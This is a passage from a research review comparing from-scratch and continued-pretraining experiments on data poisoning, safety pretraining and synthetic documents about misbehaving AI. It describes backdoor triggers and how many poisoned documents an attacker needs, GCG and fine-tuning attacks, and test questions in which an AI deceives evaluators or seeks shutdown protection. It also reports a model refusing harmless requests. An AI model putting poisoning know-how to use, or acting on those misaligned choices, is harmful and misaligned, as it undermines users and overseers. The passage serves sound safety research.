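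This seems to conflict with the contamination experiments, in which extra clean text weakened the effect of leaked test questions. One explanation, from Souly and colleagues, is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra text they train on. This also fits the contamination results. It can't explain why the amount of text made little difference within each of the two smaller model sizes, but the amount varied only fourfold there. A wider range, like the one in the contamination experiments, might have shown the same dilution.

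### Pythia learns to switch to German

Souly and colleagues ran their remaining pretraining experiments by continuing to train Pythia-6.9B, since full runs would have cost too much. EleutherAI, which developed Pythia, released its optimizer states along with its checkpoints, so the team could resume training under nearly the original conditions. One purpose was to test whether resumed training approximates training from scratch well, but they also changed the backdoor and how they measured it.

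| | From scratch | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 600M, 2B, 7B and 13B | Pythia-6.9B |
| Starting point | Random weights | Steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of 143,000 |
| Behaviour after the trigger | Gibberish | Switch from English to German |
| Measure | Increase in perplexity | Percentage of answers that switch language |
| Placement of poison | Scattered over the whole run | Concentrated in a few to a few hundred steps |

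One reason to use a second behaviour, language switching, in the continued runs was to test whether the main finding is specific to gibberish. Another was that researchers can measure language switching during pretraining. They can't do this for compliance with harmful requests, because base models continue harmful text anyway and the backdoor becomes visible only after safety training. But gibberish is just as easy to measure in Pythia. A few more continued runs with the gibberish backdoor would have formed a near pair with the from-scratch runs. Without them, we can't calculate what share of the from-scratch effect continued training reproduces.

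#### What both designs found

Both designs support the main conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage. In the continued runs, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the text from 0.1% to 5% over 300 steps. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, regardless of how much clean text came in between. The continued runs alone would have led a researcher to the right conclusion about percentages, at least for the range of sizes tested from scratch.

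The number of poisoned documents needed is much harder to transfer between the two settings. When Souly and colleagues continued training on batches made up entirely of poisoned text, the backdoor became strong after four batches. At 1,024 sequences per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned sequences, or 16 times the 250 documents that sufficed from scratch. But four full batches give the model only four updates on poisoned text, whereas 250 scattered documents almost always fall into separate batches and give it close to 250. The continued runs therefore needed fewer updates, and the larger number of sequences doesn't show that a trained model is 16 times harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that denser batches required more poisoned examples, and suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

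The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the learning rate. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the same switch to German. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. An estimate of how many documents an attacker needs therefore applies only to the training settings it came from, even for the same model and behaviour.

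#### Does the checkpoint matter?

Some findings come only from the continued runs. Souly and colleagues gave the same poisoned batches to checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway, and near the end. All three learned the backdoor equally well at the same low learning rate. At their original learning rates, they needed roughly the same number of batches to learn it, though results for the earliest checkpoint were noisier. If this holds for other behaviours, researchers can use whichever checkpoint is most convenient.

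*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a reason for caution because, in its experiments with gibberish and a switch to French, the relationship between the poisoning rate and the strength of the effect changes during training. The two results may be compatible. If the poison was present throughout training, later checkpoints had also seen more of it, whereas Souly and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same amount. Their earliest checkpoint had already trained on about 73B tokens, so their result does not cover the beginning of training.

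#### How long the backdoor lasts

Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned several copies of the halfway checkpoint in different ways until nearly every triggered answer switched language, then trained each copy for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded at different speeds across the copies, and in one copy it faded faster than in another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Two continued runs can therefore score the same right after poisoning but lead to different predictions for a finished model.

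When Souly and colleagues post-trained poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that the gibberish backdoor survived post-training. These experiments differed in their post-training as well as their starting point. The Pythia models were trained to do the opposite of the planted behaviour, while Zhang and colleagues used general training in helpfulness and safety. Souly and colleagues did not post-train their own from-scratch models, and they say that their work does not settle whether backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

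*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites both studies as evidence that poisoned behaviours survive supervised and preference training, but only the results from Zhang and colleagues show this. The paper also points out that both studies tested only what models write. Neither tested whether pretraining poison can make an AI agent take a harmful action after all the training that turns a model into an agent.

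### Ten experiments in one training run

Bordt and Pawelczyk saved compute in a different way, by putting ten experiments into one training run. Each from-scratch experiment usually needs its own model, even if it changes only a tiny part of the data. They trained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5B parameters, on 210B tokens, and the ten experiments together changed 3.7B of those tokens, or 1.8%. The run took 15 days on eight H100s, or about 2,900 chip-hours, so ten separate runs would have taken about 29,000.

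Their control is unusually good. The new model started from the same random weights as the public OLMo-2-1B and received the same batches in the same order, apart from the experimental data. It also followed the same learning-rate schedule for the first 90,000 of its 100,000 steps, and its learning rate then fell to zero over the last 10,000. As a baseline, Bordt and Pawelczyk took the public checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered its learning rate to zero in the same way, without the experiments. The two models had almost the same loss on held-out text (2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without) and almost the same accuracy on held-out benchmark questions (55.15% and 55.51%).

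Five of the experiments repeated earlier work on contamination, poisoning, the forgetting of individual batches, and two kinds of memorisation, and all five produced the expected pattern. Contamination inflated accuracy by about 1 point with four copies of a question and 19 points with 144 copies. The poisoned model leaked its prompt or wrote gibberish after the relevant trigger. Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the model before any post-training, so they replicated the finding that models learn the backdoors, but not the finding that the backdoors survive post-training.

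These successes are some evidence that the experiments did not disturb one another. But Bordt and Pawelczyk checked whether the earlier conclusions held, not whether the effects were the same size, so they would probably have missed an interaction that changed an effect by a fifth. They also report no results from the full run for two of the ten experiments, one that added news articles for later research on unlearning and one that swapped in other ordinary training text.

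### Testing for interference with short runs

To state what it means for the experiments to be independent, let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. For contamination, the outcome could be accuracy on the leaked questions. The experiments are independent if

Yᵢ(i alone) and Yᵢ(i together with any others)

have the same distribution, for every experiment and every possible set of others. Ten experiments can be combined in 1,024 ways, so a complete check from scratch is out of the question. Bordt and Pawelczyk use short continued runs instead, and call the method continual pretraining dependence testing.

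They start from the public OLMo-2-1B checkpoint at step 100,000 and train it for another 100 steps, or about 210M tokens. In each run, they replace about 1% of the text with data from one experiment, j, and then measure the outcomes of all the experiments. Each measurement gives one entry in a table:

effect of j on i = Yᵢ(j alone) − Yᵢ(no experiments)

They repeat this for every experiment, then do one more run in which the data from all of them replaces about 10% of the text. Entries where i and j are the same show an experiment's effect on its own outcome, and the other entries show interference. For example, if mathematics problems also made the model leak its prompts, the entry for mathematics and prompt leakage would be large.

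To judge whether an entry is larger than chance, Bordt and Pawelczyk trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps with no experiments and measured every outcome 20 times along the way. They count an effect as significant if it is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest of those scores.

The researchers first tried the method on a case where they expected interference, training the checkpoint on the answers to one benchmark at a time and testing it on ten. Many benchmarks affected one another. Training on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The method can therefore detect strong interference. When they applied it to the experiments themselves, every effect of one experiment on another was small and insignificant.

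Bordt and Pawelczyk again found no evidence of interference when they repeated the test with a checkpoint from step 1,000,000, a tenth as much experimental data, or OLMo-2 models with 7B and 13B parameters. With benchmarks, interference was slightly stronger at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one. They also tried runs of 50 and 500 steps, but only with benchmarks, and the pattern was similar.

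### Interference that a short run could miss

The test shows that 100 steps of one experiment's data do not visibly change another experiment's outcome in a model that is already well trained. In the full run, however, the experiments ran side by side for 100,000 steps, and a disturbance too weak to detect after 100 steps could build up. The full run also began with random weights, whereas the checkpoint had already trained for as long as the entire run. If, as Glarou and Jaggi suggested, models early in training have not yet separated related subjects, interference could be strongest then. A repeat at step 5,000 would therefore be more informative than the one at step 1,000,000, which is even further from that stage.

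The test's threshold for significance also means it can miss small interactions. In the larger models, scores on the mathematics problems varied by about 1 point without any intervention. If benchmark accuracy varies as much, the test could miss an interaction as large as the whole effect of four copies of a test question in the full run. This hardly affects the conclusion about 144 copies, but it matters a lot for experiments with small effects.

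A direct check would be to train a few models from scratch, each with one experiment, and compare their results with those of the shared run. Doing this for the three experiments most likely to interfere would take about 8,600 chip-hours at this model size, less than a third of the chip-hours needed to run all ten separately.

### Predicting the size of an effect

Bordt and Pawelczyk designed the short runs to detect interference, but some of their results can also serve as near pairs. The best example is mathematics, for which they added 180M tokens of synthetic school problems to the full run. For both the short runs and the full run, they report accuracy on the easiest of these problems, which take one step to solve. The shares in the table are calculated here from their figures.

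| Run | Mathematics tokens | Share of all text | Gain on one-step problems | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 180M | 0.09% | 60.4 points | 100% |
| Continued, 100 steps | About 2.1M | 1% | 45.4 points | 75% |
| Continued, 100 steps | About 0.2M | 0.1% | About 20 points | About 33% |

The run in the last row had nearly the same concentration of mathematics as the full run, and it produced a third of the gain with a thousandth of the training. Raising the concentration tenfold increased this to three quarters of the full run's gain. Short continued runs can therefore show that an intervention works, even with a tiny dose.

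The percentages are less reliable as estimates of how much of the learning a short run reproduces. The from-scratch model solved 99.6% of one-step problems, so it had almost no room to improve, which makes the continued runs look better by comparison. One-step problems may also test little more than familiarity with the format. On ten-step problems, the from-scratch model scored 9.1% and its baseline 4.8%, but Bordt and Pawelczyk give no matching figures for the short runs. A model could plausibly learn the format in 100 training steps but need far more training to learn ten-step reasoning. The baselines also differ slightly because the full run ended with a falling learning rate and the short runs did not.

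The size of the effect also depended heavily on the checkpoint. The same kind of short run raised accuracy by 45.4 points in the 1B model, 18.2 in the 7B model and 7.6 in the 13B model. The 7B checkpoint could already solve about 80% of the problems, so it had at most about 20 points to gain, and its smaller gain does not mean that larger models learn less from mathematics data. A 7B model trained from scratch with the extra problems would start without that ability, but so would its untreated control, which might also reach 80% by the end of training. The 18.2-point gain could then be a fair prediction of the effect in a fully trained 7B model but a poor one for a model stopped early.

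The poisoning experiments provide a second near pair, whose behaviours match more closely than those in the pair from Souly and colleagues. The full run and the short runs both used the backdoor that makes a model repeat its prompt, with the same model family and type of measure. The full run contained about 210M tokens of this data and the main short run about 2.1M. Prompt leakage rose significantly in both. Bordt and Pawelczyk plot the amount of leakage but do not give the numbers, so it is unknown how much of the full run's effect the short run reproduced.

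They also used continued runs to plan part of the full run. In one experiment, they wanted the model to learn facts about invented subjects, such as a Martian government, and adjusted the number of relevant texts every 1,000 steps. They first used continued runs to find how much probability the model had to assign to the facts before it could answer questions about them, and set a target average of 0.08. The full run ended at 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. They don't report the accuracy that the continued runs had predicted for 0.05, so it's unclear how good the calibration was.

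One of the ten experiments could not be tested in a short run. Bordt and Pawelczyk had removed every exact copy of 1,000 passages from the training data to see whether the model could still complete them word for word. It completed 74.4% of them, presumably because many were software licences and other stock text that exists in numerous near-copies. A continued run can't repeat this experiment because the checkpoint has already been trained on the passages, and leaving them out for another 100 steps has no significant effect. Late filtering has the same problem, since it begins after the model has already been trained on the unwanted text.

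## 2025 to 2026: Starting safety data early or late in pretraining

Filtering keeps harmful text away from a model, but it also leaves the model little chance to learn why someone might refuse a harmful request. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information but change how the text presents it. They trained all their models from random weights. Several of the same researchers later varied how far into training the altered text first appeared, which is the closest published work to a paired comparison for this kind of data.

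### Rewriting harmful web text

The models have 1.7B parameters and follow the recipe of SmolLM2, an open family of small models. Their 600B tokens of training text come from educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Two classifiers scored the web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the researchers used the higher score.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3, adding explanations and warnings, which produced more than 100B tokens. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and says why. Llama also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which the researchers call moral education.

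Maini and colleagues also tagged harmful text that they had not rewritten. They inserted a special token at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and never used it in safe text. This resembles the conditional training of Korbak and colleagues, but there is no matching tag for safe text that a user could put at the start of a prompt, so Maini and colleagues needed another way to use the harmfulness tag.

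Their method, SafeBeam, keeps several candidate continuations of a prompt at once. After extending each candidate y by one token, it computes

p(tag | y)

which is the probability that the harmfulness tag would come next. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest values, then keeps the most probable of the rest. If one continuation of a question about locks is drifting towards burglary and another towards hiring a locksmith, the tag should be likelier after the first, and SafeBeam should drop it.

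### What the models gained from scratch

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests a model complies with. Before any post-training, the rate was 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After all the models had instruction tuning that included refusals, their rates barely differed. Maini and colleagues call these rates near zero, but they also write that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled to 38.8% in the next step, which implies that it started at about 10%.

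The next step was fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no safety content. In the table, each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above. The last column is an average over nine ordinary benchmarks.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
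| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | Not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4% | Not reported |

Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than refusals (8.5 points) or rewritten text (10.2 points), although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. They also warn that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but their benchmarks show no such loss. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the model trained only on safe text scored 34.6%, slightly above the 33.0% of the model also trained on rewritten text.

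A model can also lower its attack success rate by refusing too many requests. Maini and colleagues found no excessive refusal on 300 harmless requests that look suspicious. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which proposes a competing method, gives two counterexamples from ordinary requests. The safety-pretrained model declined to use a Shakespearean style for a trip to Japan, and it refused to help with a diaper advertisement because the product was for children. These examples show that the model sometimes refuses harmless requests, but not how often.

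### Tags in pretraining or only in instruction tuning

To compare an early and a late start directly, Maini and colleagues took a model with standard pretraining and introduced the tag only during instruction tuning. After the mathematics fine-tuning, attacks on this model succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for the model that had seen tags throughout pretraining. They conclude that late tagging is brittle.

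Adding tags late lowered the ordinary model's 38.8% rate by about 8.8 points, or about 29% of the early model's improvement. This percentage probably understates the effect of the late tags, because the early model's 8% rate matches that of the model that also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral education. If they are the same model, most of its improvement came from those other interventions. Adding tags and SafeBeam to them lowered the rate by 11.6 points (from 20.0% to 8.4%). By that measure, the late tags reproduced about three quarters of the effect.

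Late tagging compares less favorably in proportional terms, since it removed 23% of the remaining successful attacks while early tagging removed 58%. The early model also saw tags again during instruction tuning, so it had more exposure to them at both stages. A fair test would need a model trained with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education from the start and tags only at the end.

### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

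In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) kept the model size, 600B-token budget and source data fixed, but started the interventions at 0%, 20% or 60% of the budget and continued them to the end. One set of models received all the interventions, including tags, and another received only the rewritten text and refusals. Sam and colleagues report using the same hyperparameters as SmolLM2 and don't mention resetting the learning rate when the interventions began. Such a reset complicated the continued runs that Korbak and colleagues started at 50% and 90%.

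Before the switch, however, the models trained only on text that the classifiers had scored as safe. A late start here therefore continues training from a checkpoint that has seen only filtered text, so it tests whether a model can learn safe behaviour late, but not whether it can unlearn harmful behaviour. That checkpoint isn't necessarily well behaved, since Maini and colleagues found that training only on safe text led to more successful attacks.

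A fourth model, labelled 100%, trained on safe text throughout. It is an untreated control with the same amount of training.

Each run took 32 H100s six to seven days, or roughly 4,600 to 5,400 chip-hours. Starting from a saved checkpoint 60% of the way through pretraining would take 40% of that compute. Even the latest start left 240B tokens of training, whereas the shortest continued runs by Tice and colleagues used 1B, so the study doesn't show whether a brief continued run would work.

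Sam and colleagues tested the models with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, in which the model picks each token at random from the ten most probable. They show the attack rates in a plot but don't give the numbers. The table shows which starting point for the safety data did best.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, harmful text to complete | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
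| After mathematics fine-tuning | 20%, with 0% also good | 0% |
| Automatically optimised attacks | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The optimised attacks come from GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. Here it ran for 500 steps, with the goal of making the model begin its answer with "Sure".

With ordinary sampling, late starts matched or beat the from-scratch run before the researchers fine-tuned the models on mathematics. If the from-scratch run improved on the control at all, the late starts reproduced at least 100% of that improvement. The start at 60% of pretraining fell behind the earlier ones only after the mathematics fine-tuning.

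With SafeBeam, the earliest start was best in every test except the optimised attacks. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs long training to predict the tag reliably. The earlier results for conditional training are consistent with this, since that method also depended on a special token and worked better with an early start. The 20% and 60% starts did better against optimised attacks, which is harder to explain and which the researchers call surprising.

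#### Refusals and internal representations

Starting safety data at 0% or 20% of pretraining led to slightly more compliance with harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, under ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, early starts caused modestly more refusals, but a larger share of the remaining answers were helpful. The researchers think a more accurate tag lets SafeBeam discard bad candidates more precisely. General ability changed little and was slightly better on average with early starts.

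Sam and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell harmful from safe web text using only a model's activations. They trained each probe on 500 examples of each kind. Starting safety data earlier made the two kinds easier to separate, slightly without tags and more clearly with them. But the 0% start did not do best against attacks under ordinary sampling, so a model can evidently represent the difference well without acting on it.

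### Late starts had fewer safety tokens

Models that started the interventions later also saw less safety data. If the interventions made up a constant share of the text once they began, a model that started them 20% of the way through pretraining saw 80% as much safety data as one that had them from the beginning, and a model that started at 60% saw 40% as much. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but point out that more safety tokens did not consistently make a model safer. They infer that quantity alone does not explain the effect of timing.

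This inference is reasonable for ordinary sampling, where models with fewer safety tokens often did better. But too much safety text could itself be harmful, in which case the later starts did better because they had less of it. The inference doesn't apply to most of the SafeBeam results, because the model with the most safety tokens was also the safest, and the amount of safety data alone could explain that. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that safety interventions have more impact the earlier they begin. This is a fair summary of most of the SafeBeam results but not of those with ordinary sampling.

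Chance is another possible explanation, since the error bars on the attack rates cover five rounds of sampling, not five training runs.

None of the models separates the effect of dose from that of timing. One test would be to introduce the safety data 60% of the way through pretraining at 2.5 times its usual concentration, which would match the from-scratch dose. Another would be to include it from the start at 40% of its usual concentration, which would match the dose of a model that starts at 60%.

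### The same amount of data, early or late

Feng and colleagues did run an experiment with equal doses, though with text about music instead of safety data. They trained 135M-parameter models on about 10B tokens of web text and gave each one a single pass over 30M, 150M or 300M tokens about music. They mixed a fraction λ of the music text into pretraining and trained the model on the rest afterwards in a separate stage, so λ = 1 corresponds to a from-scratch run and λ = 0 to a continued run. They then fine-tuned every model on chemistry text to see how much it would forget.

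Immediately after training on the music text, models that had seen it late predicted music better. After the chemistry fine-tuning, models that had seen more of the music text early did better, having kept more of what they learned. Feng and colleagues conclude that it is best to split the data between early and late training, since concentrated late training has a stronger immediate effect and early exposure makes the effect last.

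In another experiment, every model trained on the music text until it stopped improving. The models then scored almost the same, regardless of what they had seen in pretraining, but those with more early exposure still forgot less. Similarly, the attack rates of the safety-pretrained models and the ordinary one differed little after instruction tuning but diverged after the mathematics fine-tuning. An accurate score taken straight after a continued training run can therefore still mislead a developer whose users will fine-tune the model.

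It is uncertain how far this result applies to safety, because refusing a request is a habit, whereas predicting text about music is a kind of knowledge. Feng and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used 1B-parameter models, and when they replaced the early music data with instructions, which are closer to safety training. But they measured only prediction error, and they used only music data in the comparison with equal doses.

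### Toxic text can make a model easier to correct

The model trained only on safe text had the highest attack rate in the *Safety Pretraining* table. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. Tice and colleagues cite this result to support their similar finding that adding accounts of well-behaved AI helped more than removing accounts of misbehaving AI.

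Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on toxic language in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained OLMo-1B models from scratch on about 20B tokens of C4, a cleaned web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the text, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. They trained two models on each mixture, then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups.

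| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Preference training | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Steering here means shifting the activations of 30 attention heads, components that carry information between tokens, away from toxicity while the model writes. The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic but became less toxic than the clean model under every correction. Beyond 10% 4chan text, the benefit to steering began to shrink.

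Li and colleagues explain this through the way models store concepts. A model has more concepts than independent directions in its activations, so some of them must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

entanglement(i) = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares one completely. In very small models trained on artificial sequences, rare concepts were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap. If toxicity overlaps with something harmless, steering away from one also damages the other. In the OLMo models, the evidence is thinner. Probes for toxicity were more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text, but only by about one percentage point on average.

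The advantage is also smaller than it appears in the table, because steering reduces general ability, and strong steering reduced it more in the 4chan model. On a second set of prompts, the two models had about equally low toxicity at similar prediction errors. The 4chan model scored 14.28 with medium steering and an error of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.33 with strong steering and an error of 2.88. Strong steering cut the success rate of GCG attacks to 38.5% in the 4chan model and 46% in the clean one, but with 200 prompts per model, this gap could be due to chance.

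Given these results, the filtered checkpoints of Sam and colleagues may not represent the public checkpoints most researchers would use well. A public checkpoint has been trained on plenty of toxic text, so it may already represent toxicity clearly and respond well to late safety data. It may also have learned behaviors that the late data has to overcome. Nobody has started the *Safety Pretraining* interventions partway through training from both kinds of checkpoint, so it is unknown which effect is larger.

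### Attacks on the filtered models

The biology models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted fine-tuning attacks because filtering had removed specific facts from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering would be less effective against a general tendency to comply with harmful requests, which depends more on style than on facts. To test this, they attacked two of the instruction-tuned models from Maini and colleagues, the one trained on unaltered data and one trained on data with harmful text filtered out.

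They fine-tuned each model on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, for about 1,200 steps, and graded the responses to 250 new requests. On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable when the attacker put examples of compliance in the prompt. In contrast to the fine-tuning result here, Maini and colleagues' safe-only model did somewhat worse after mathematics fine-tuning, but neither result suggests that filtering alone gives much protection against fine-tuning attacks.

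Circuit breaking, applied after pretraining, did protect both models, although in the biology experiments it had been far easier to undo than filtering from scratch. The late intervention therefore worked better than the early one at reducing compliance with harmful requests, but the early one was only a filter. O'Brien and colleagues did not test the models with rewritten text, refusals or tags. Circuit breaking also had the advantage that its training examples came from the same dataset as the attacks and the test requests. The researchers caution that much larger models may behave differently.

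## 2026: Documents about AI behaviour, added throughout or at the end

Language models train on a lot of text about AI, from novels about murderous computers to technical essays on how an AI system might deceive its developers. Tice and colleagues asked whether a model that trains on many accounts of badly behaved AI becomes more likely to behave that way, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. They tested this with synthetic documents about AI systems acting well or badly. Some models trained on these documents from the start of training, and others only during midtraining or after it. All the models then went through the same post-training.

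### Questions with two answers

The test has 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI has to design its successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, sacrificing its own preferences, or it can make the successor loyal to the AI's current values but seemingly obedient to evaluators, which counts as misaligned. Across the test, the misaligned action usually gets the AI something that would help with almost any goal, such as more resources or protection from shutdown.

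Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from published texts on AI safety, basing 2,671 on articles, essays and podcast transcripts and 1,503 on a textbook. For every article question, other language models wrote thousands of documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses well, and thousands more in which it chooses badly. The documents imitate formats such as research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and plot summaries. The textbook questions have no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the training text. The test is fairly mild because the textbook questions have the same format as the article questions and cover similar risks.

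The score is the percentage of misaligned choices, averaged over eight versions of the prompt that vary the layout and the order of the options. A model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores 50%. The untreated base model scored 45% on the article questions, so it chose the aligned action only slightly more often than guessing would. The questions are easy for a capable model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

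### Three places to add the documents

| | From scratch | Midtraining only | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Untreated checkpoint after 500B tokens | Finished untreated base model |
| Synthetic tokens | About 5.5B | About 0.5B | 0.5B |
| Other text during treatment | 550B tokens | 50B tokens | 0.5B tokens of replay |
| Synthetic share of the text | About 1% | About 1% | 50% |

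Tice and colleagues trained each design once with good documents and once with bad ones. The from-scratch and midtraining-only models received the same synthetic mixture during midtraining, so they differ mainly in the 5B synthetic tokens that the from-scratch models saw earlier.

The smaller dose is still large compared with the test. The documents average between 700 and 1,500 tokens, so 0.5B tokens would provide more than a hundred documents per article question if spread evenly.

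### Base models changed more when the documents came late

The table shows the percentage of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Documents | Design | Article questions | Textbook questions | Share reproduced, article questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untreated | 44.7 | 39.6 | Not applicable |
| Good | From scratch | 9.2 | 5.9 | 100% |
| Good | Midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 109% |
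| Good | Continued | 0.9 | 0.6 | 123% |
| Bad | From scratch | 50.8 | 40.1 | 100% |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 369% |
| Bad | Continued | 73.5 | 67.9 | 472% |

The later either kind of document appeared, the more the base model changed. With good documents, the continued model chose the misaligned action about a tenth as often as the from-scratch model, a bigger difference than the share of 123% suggests.

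The shares for bad documents are very large partly because the from-scratch effect, which is the denominator, is small. The from-scratch model moved only 6 points, to about the level of guessing, and hardly moved at all on the textbook questions. The late models came to clearly prefer the misaligned action on both sets of questions. A researcher who tried only continued training would have greatly overestimated the effect of bad documents spread through pretraining.

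A larger dose evidently didn't produce a larger effect in these base models. Tice and colleagues also tested the models every 8.4B tokens during midtraining, and scores usually settled fairly early. At a synthetic share of 1%, 8.4B tokens contain about 84M tokens of the documents, so a much smaller dose might have been enough.

In the same checkpoints, the from-scratch model with bad documents became substantially less misaligned over the first 8.4B tokens of midtraining, although it was still receiving bad documents at the same rate. This drop is unexplained, and Tice and colleagues found no obvious fault in their setup. Midtraining also introduced 1B tokens of multiple-choice questions, so unfamiliarity with the format may have affected the earlier score.

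Stories about good characters lowered misalignment far less than the targeted documents did. Tice and colleagues tested two collections of stories in place of the targeted documents, in separate midtraining runs on text without most discussion of AI. One collection, with about 881M tokens, added kindly AI characters to classic fiction, and the other followed virtuous characters identified by a special token. The researchers suggest that the stories had less effect because many of their tokens go to plot and scenery, but also that the targeted documents may have done better because they resemble the test. If so, the large late effects partly reflect how well a model learns the expected answer to a familiar kind of question.

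### After post-training

Tice and colleagues post-trained every model on about 2.15 million conversations and then gave it preference training. They then repeated the test with several system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices on the article questions with no system prompt and with a prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

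| Documents | Design | No system prompt | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untreated | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Good | From scratch | 13.2 | 9.3 |
| Good | Midtraining only | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Good | Continued | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Bad | From scratch | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Bad | Midtraining only | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Bad | Continued | 45.7 | 42.6 |

#### Good documents

With good documents, the continued run reproduced 91% of the from-scratch improvement without a system prompt and almost exactly 100% with one, using an eleventh as much synthetic text. The midtraining-only model reproduced 49% and 81%, respectively, although it had as many synthetic tokens as the continued model and was trained on them earlier.

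The from-scratch model's narrow lead is fairly consistent. Tice and colleagues also added good documents to models trained on filtered text, so there are 16 comparisons across two sets of questions, four system prompts and two kinds of base text. The from-scratch model had the lowest misalignment in 14 of them, and the midtraining-only model had the highest in 15. But the comparisons reuse the same six models, so one unlucky training run could affect eight comparisons.

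Post-training made the models trained on good documents worse, especially those that saw the documents late. With a system prompt similar to the wording used for the base models ("You are an AI assistant"), the from-scratch model's rate rose from 9.2% to 12.4%, the midtraining-only model's from 6.0% to 20.2%, and the continued model's from 0.9% to 14.4%. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to a mismatch between the safety examples in post-training, which mostly concern toxic language and dangerous requests, and the test, which concerns deception and power-seeking. Testing the continued model only before post-training would therefore have overstated the benefit that remained afterward.

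These results don't show that an assistant needs such documents to do well on the test. OLMo-3 7B, which had far more pretraining and its own post-training, scored 15.2% without a system prompt, the same as the continued model.

#### Bad documents

Documents about misbehaving AI had opposite effects in the two designs. Without a system prompt, the from-scratch model finished 8 points below the untreated model, meaning that it behaved better on this test. The midtraining-only and continued models finished 10 and 11 points above the untreated model, so the shares of the from-scratch effect reproduced were −121% and −135%. Across all four system prompts, the latter two models finished 6 to 11 points above the untreated model on the article questions, but sometimes only 3 points above it on the textbook questions.

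Tice and colleagues connect the from-scratch result to the earlier finding that toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to correct. A comparison of the from-scratch and midtraining-only models gives this some support. Both saw the same bad documents in midtraining, but the model that had also seen them in pretraining finished with a rate 18 points lower after post-training. With good documents, the extra exposure lowered the rate by 11 points. Early documents of either kind seem to have made post-training more effective, perhaps because they taught the model about the choices in question. But there is only one model of each type, and this doesn't explain why the continued model with good documents also did well.

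### Controls, data order and chance

The runs with opposite documents partly make up for the lack of a continued run on ordinary text alone. The continued runs on documents about good and bad AI behaviour used the same number of tokens and learning rate, so the difference between them must come mainly from the documents.

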